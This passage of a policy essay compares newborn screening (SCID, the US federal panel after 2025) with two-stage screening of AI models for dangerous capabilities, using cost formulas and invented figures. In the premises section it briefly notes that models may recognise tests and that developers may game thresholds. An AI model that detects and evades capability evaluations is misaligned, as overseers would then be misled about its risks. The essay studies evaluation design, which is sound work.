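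Before the committee would consider a full nomination, nominators had to show that a test existed, that doctors agreed on a case definition, and that an approved treatment worked if it started before symptoms. They also had to cite a population study that had found at least one affected baby.

### Severe combined immunodeficiency

Finding even one baby with a rare disease may be hard. Babies with severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID) can die of infections, but a bone marrow transplant or gene therapy can treat them effectively. Researchers published a blood-spot test in 2005, and Wisconsin began the first pilot in 2008. The committee voted against SCID in 2009, citing five gaps in the evidence, including that population screening had not yet found a confirmed case. After receiving more information, the committee recommended screening for SCID in February 2010, and the health secretary accepted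 the recommendation that May.

Finding no case was weak evidence against the test. *Newborn screening for severe combined immunodeficiency in 11 screening programs* (2014) gives the estimated incidence as 1 in 100,000 births. At that rate, a state that screened 70,000 babies with a perfect test would have an even chance of finding no cases, and it would need to screen about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the committee's worry was reasonable, because until a pilot finds a case, nobody has shown that the whole process works, from the flag to the treatment of a baby who still looks well.

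The National Academies call this a "chicken or the egg" dilemma, because the best evidence about screening comes from screening. Before screening starts, doctors mostly see the sickest patients. Screening also finds children with mild or late-onset forms, and for some of them a risky treatment such as a stem cell transplant may do more harm than good. So a disease can look like a good candidate when it is added to the list and a worse one a few years later. Yet there is no formal procedure for removing a disease that turns out to fail the criteria.

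Every US newborn screening programme had adopted the SCID test by 2018, and survival among affected babies has improved significantly. Britain has not adopted it. *SCID*, the UK National Screening Committee's recommendation after a review in November 2025, advises against screening for now. The committee says it does not know how many healthy babies the test would flag, how best to care for babies whose low white-cell counts have other causes, how many affected babies are born to families who already know of the disease, or how laboratories would cope. It is waiting for the results of a trial in the English health service.

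In New York in 2025, 139 of the 146 babies referred for SCID had no confirmed diagnosis. The United States accepted that rate of false alarms in order to find the other seven, while the other country wants to measure its own rate first.

### The federal list since 2025

The health secretary ended the advisory committee on 1 April 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary later told Congress that the committee had been unable to produce new recommendations for two years. The committee had already sent Duchenne muscular dystrophy and metachromatic leukodystrophy for full evidence reviews but had not voted on either. HRSA asked for public comments instead and recommended both diseases, and the secretary added them to the recommended screening panel on 16 December 2025.

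The case for screening newborns for metachromatic leukodystrophy is strong. HRSA's *Addition of Metachromatic Leukodystrophy to the Recommended Uniform Screening Panel* (2025) explains that untreated children with the early form die at five or six, while some of the first children to have gene therapy are now in their mid-teens. Of the 98 people who commented, 96 were in favour, and supporters described the test as highly accurate.

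Duchenne is a harder case. Of 379 responses, 366 supported adding it, but the few opponents raised objections that bear on the central criteria. They said that the test has many false positives and unclear cut-offs, and that no data show a benefit from treating newborns. HRSA replied that further tests on the same blood spot could remove false positives. It accepted that researchers still have to establish when to start treatment, but argued that an early diagnosis would let doctors monitor the child and begin treatment before serious decline. That may be right, but it is a weaker claim than high certainty of a net benefit. The 97 per cent support doesn't settle the question, since people with a stake in the disease are the most likely to respond.

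In August 2026, HRSA announced a replacement for the committee. It is giving $700,000 to the Association of Public Health Laboratories to run a workgroup that will meet at least three times a year and recommend diseases for the screening list. The secretary still makes the final decision. The announcement describes a process for adding diseases to the list but not for removing them. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) is coordinating a separate body, which held its first in-person session in July 2026 and will publish its own evidence reviews.

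### The break-even point

For AI models, a short calculation can compare screening first with fully evaluating every model. Let *S* be the cost of screening one model, *E* the cost of a full evaluation and *M* the cost of missing a dangerous model. As before, *p* is the base rate and *Se* is the screen's sensitivity. Let *f* be the share of models the screen flags. Assume for now that a full evaluation is always right.

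Evaluating every model then costs *E* per model and misses nothing. Screening first costs *S* for every model, *E* for each flagged one and *M* for each dangerous one that passes. It is cheaper on average when

*S* + *f* × *E* + *p* × (1 − *Se*) × *M* < *E*

which rearranges to

(1 − *f*) × *E* > *S* + *p* × (1 − *Se*) × *M*

The left side is the amount saved by skipping full evaluations. The right side includes the cost of screening and the cases the screen misses.

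Suppose the screen costs $20,000 and the full evaluation $2 million, and the screen has the same invented sensitivity of 95 per cent and specificity of 70 per cent as before. If 30 per cent of models are dangerous, the screen flags 49.5 per cent of all models. For 1,000 models, screening first saves $990 million after paying for the screens but misses 15 dangerous models, which is a saving of $66 million per miss. If a miss costs more than that, the evaluator should skip the screen and fully evaluate every model.

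If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the screen saves slightly more, about $1.38 billion, and the expected number of misses falls to 0.05. The screen is then worth having if each miss costs less than about $27.6 billion.

There is also a third option, which is to test nothing. Screening first is better than that when the harm it prevents is worth more than the testing, or

*p* × *Se* × *M* > *S* + *f* × *E*

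So for each base rate, screening first is the best of the three options only within a certain range.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Better than no testing if a miss costs more than | Better than evaluating every model if a miss costs less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $654 million | $27.6 billion |
| 1% | $67 million | $2.7 billion |
| 5% | $14 million | $526 million |
| 30% | $3.5 million | $66 million |
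| 80% | $2.2 million | $8.5 million |

Newborn screening is well within the range where a screen is worth having. Take the hypothetical disease that affects 1 baby in 10,000, and the Dutch prices of €94 for a screen and €1,024 for a diagnosis. Doctors should give every baby the diagnostic tests only if a missed case costs more than about €930 million. The advantage of screening is even larger than this suggests, because the €94 covers tests for many diseases.

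The cost of missing a dangerous AI model is much harder to estimate. It is the average harm that safeguards would have prevented, not the cost of the worst disaster. If a missed model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 billion of preventable damage, a miss costs $100 million on average, and at a base rate of 30 per cent the screen loses more than it saves. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, a miss costs $10 million on average and the screen is worth having. Nobody can say with confidence which chance is closer to the truth.

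### Five premises

The break-even formula takes several things for granted. Set out in full, the argument for two stages has five premises:

1. Few of the babies or models have the condition.
2. The screen flags nearly all of those that do.
3. Follow-up testing reliably tells true cases from false alarms.
4. Finding a case early lets somebody do something useful about it.
5. The babies or models do not adapt to the test.

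Screening for spinal muscular atrophy comes close to meeting all five. For AI, whether a screen is worth having depends on the kind of model. A company's *flagship* is its most capable model at the time. Evaluators could also test smaller models, *fine-tuned* versions (trained further for a particular purpose) and *checkpoints* (copies the developer saves during training).

Dangerous capabilities are probably not rare among flagship models, since the leading developers have sometimes been unable to rule them out. They should be much rarer among the thousands of small models and fine-tuned versions, where false alarms become the main expense. If one in 1,000 small models is dangerous, the hypothetical screen flags about 300 models to find it, and evaluating them costs $600 million. A specificity of 99 per cent would cut this to 11 models and $22 million. Screening would then be better than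 no testing if a miss cost more than $44 million, rather than $654 million. A screen for small models therefore needs either high specificity or a cheap second-tier test, as newborn screens do.

**Sensitivity.** A benchmark can catch nearly every dangerous flagship by flagging nearly every flagship, but such a screen is useless. Even if misses did no harm, a screen would save money only if the share of models that pass it were larger than *S* ÷ *E*, which is 1 per cent here.

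For fine-tuned versions, sensitivity depends on what the screen measures. Heim and Koessler advised against counting the compute used in fine-tuning, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times, often without the original developer's involvement, so measuring it again each time would be impractical. But they cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, while a screen based on pretraining compute would give it the same score as before. A short benchmark run on the fine-tuned version is more likely to detect the change.

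AI has no reference test, so a full evaluation can be wrong about any kind of model. This makes screening first look better against fully evaluating every model, because a dangerous model that the screen passes might have passed the evaluation too. Suppose a full evaluation detects only a share *c* of dangerous models, and the two tests err independently. The most a miss can cost before screening first becomes more expensive is then the limit for a perfect evaluation divided by *c*. With *c* at 50 per cent and a base rate of 30 per cent, that limit doubles from $66 million to $132 million. But this is a weak reason to screen first, because both policies now miss at least half of the dangerous models. The money might do more good if it were spent on better evaluations.

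**Useful action.** Developers can add safeguards to a flagship model after release, but not to a small model with public weights, so they have to screen the small model before release. They have the most freedom to act at a checkpoint, because nobody outside the company has used the model yet. A checkpoint is therefore the nearest AI equivalent of Wilson and Jungner's early stage.

The developer of a flagship model can avoid a full evaluation by choosing an easy cut-off or training the model just below a compute threshold, and the model itself may recognise the test. Newborn screening does not have this problem, because a baby cannot lower its phenylalanine to pass. If such adaptation cut the invented screen's sensitivity from 95 to 70 per cent, the limit at a base rate of 30 per cent would fall from $66 million to under $13 million. The screen would also flag fewer models, so the evaluator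 would record a larger saving. Early checkpoints are presumably less able to recognise a test. Most people who fine-tune a small model have little reason to cheat on a screen, but somebody training one to do harm will not submit it for screening.

Overall, checkpoints are the best candidates for screening. Evaluating 50 of them fully would cost $100 million, which could exceed the computing cost of the training run, whereas screening them would cost $1 million. Missing a dangerous capability is also less serious at a checkpoint, because the next checkpoint is tested too and the finished model can still be fully evaluated. Flagship models about to be released are the worst candidates, because there are few of them, they are often close to a threshold, and a mistake would affect the public.

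### Too few models to set a cut-off

Even where the premises hold, someone has to choose the cut-off, and for AI there are very few confirmed cases to choose it from. Suppose a regulator sets it at the lowest score of any model already known to be dangerous. If the next dangerous model is similar to the earlier ones, it is as likely as any of them to have the lowest score of the whole group. With *n* known cases, the chance that the new model scores below the cut-off and passes is therefore

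1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

With four known cases, the regulator should expect to miss one dangerous model in five. An expected sensitivity of 95 per cent requires 19 known cases. By the estimated rate, about that many babies with SCID are born in the United States every six months. A regulator might wait years for 19 dangerous models that are separate cases, and by then the early ones would be a poor guide to new models built differently.

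The regulator can lower the cut-off to miss fewer dangerous models, but this would also flag more harmless ones. Pooling results across developers would help more, as pooling did for rare metabolic diseases.

### Base rates that rise

The base rate also changes with each generation of models, so a screen that was worth having can stop being worth it. If a miss costs $200 million, then with the invented costs and accuracy, screening first is cheaper than evaluating every model as long as fewer than about 12 per cent of models are dangerous. If the share starts at 2 per cent and doubles with each generation, the screen is worth having for the first three generations but not for the fourth, when the share reaches 16 per cent.

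An evaluator could easily fail to notice that the base rate had risen. Between the first generation and the fourth, the share of models flagged would rise only from 31 to 40 per cent, because false alarms make up most of the flags at first. Among 20 models, that is a rise from six flags to eight, which could just as well be chance. The evaluator would have to estimate the base rate another way, for instance by fully evaluating a random sample of models regardless of their screening results.

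The base rate of an inherited disease is steady enough that a state can leave its decision to screen in place for decades. The federal list has no procedure for removing diseases, which is a nuisance but rarely causes problems quickly. An AI screen with no scheduled review could be outdated within a year or two.

### When evaluators cannot test everything

Evaluators have a good reply to much of this. The break-even formula compares screening first with evaluating every model, but they don't have the staff, computing power or time to evaluate every model before release. They have to choose which ones to evaluate, and choosing with a crude test is better than choosing blindly.

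The invented figures support them. Suppose 50 new models appear, 15 of them dangerous, and evaluators can manage ten full evaluations. If they pick ten models at random, they will find three dangerous ones on average. If they screen all 50 first and pick ten of the 25 or so that the screen flags, they will find nearly six. Screening nearly doubles the number found for $1 million, half the price of one full evaluation. It would still be worth doing if a miss cost far more than $66 million, because evaluators can't carry out the better alternative of fully evaluating all 50 models.

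Considering how much harm each model might cause, as well as its score, could further improve the choice of which models to evaluate fully. A popular model with a middling score may deserve a full evaluation more than a high-scoring model with few users. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models, although nobody knows that number before release.

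Limited evaluation capacity is a weaker reason to use a screen when the developer could expand that capacity. For thousands of small models, the shortage of evaluators is real and probably permanent. For a few flagship models, it is partly a choice, because a developer that can afford the training run can usually afford the evaluation and could delay the release to make time for it. Evaluators take time to gain experience, however much money is available, which is a reason to start training more of them now.

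The reply justifies using a screen to decide which models to evaluate *first*, but it doesn't justify treating the others as safe. In the example, about 15 flagged models never get an evaluation, and eight or nine of them are dangerous. If their developers keep provisional safeguards until an evaluator is free, and the safeguards work, the only unprotected dangerous models are those that passed the screen, fewer than one on average. If the developers treat the lack of an evaluation as a pass, about nine of all 15 dangerous models in the example are unprotected.
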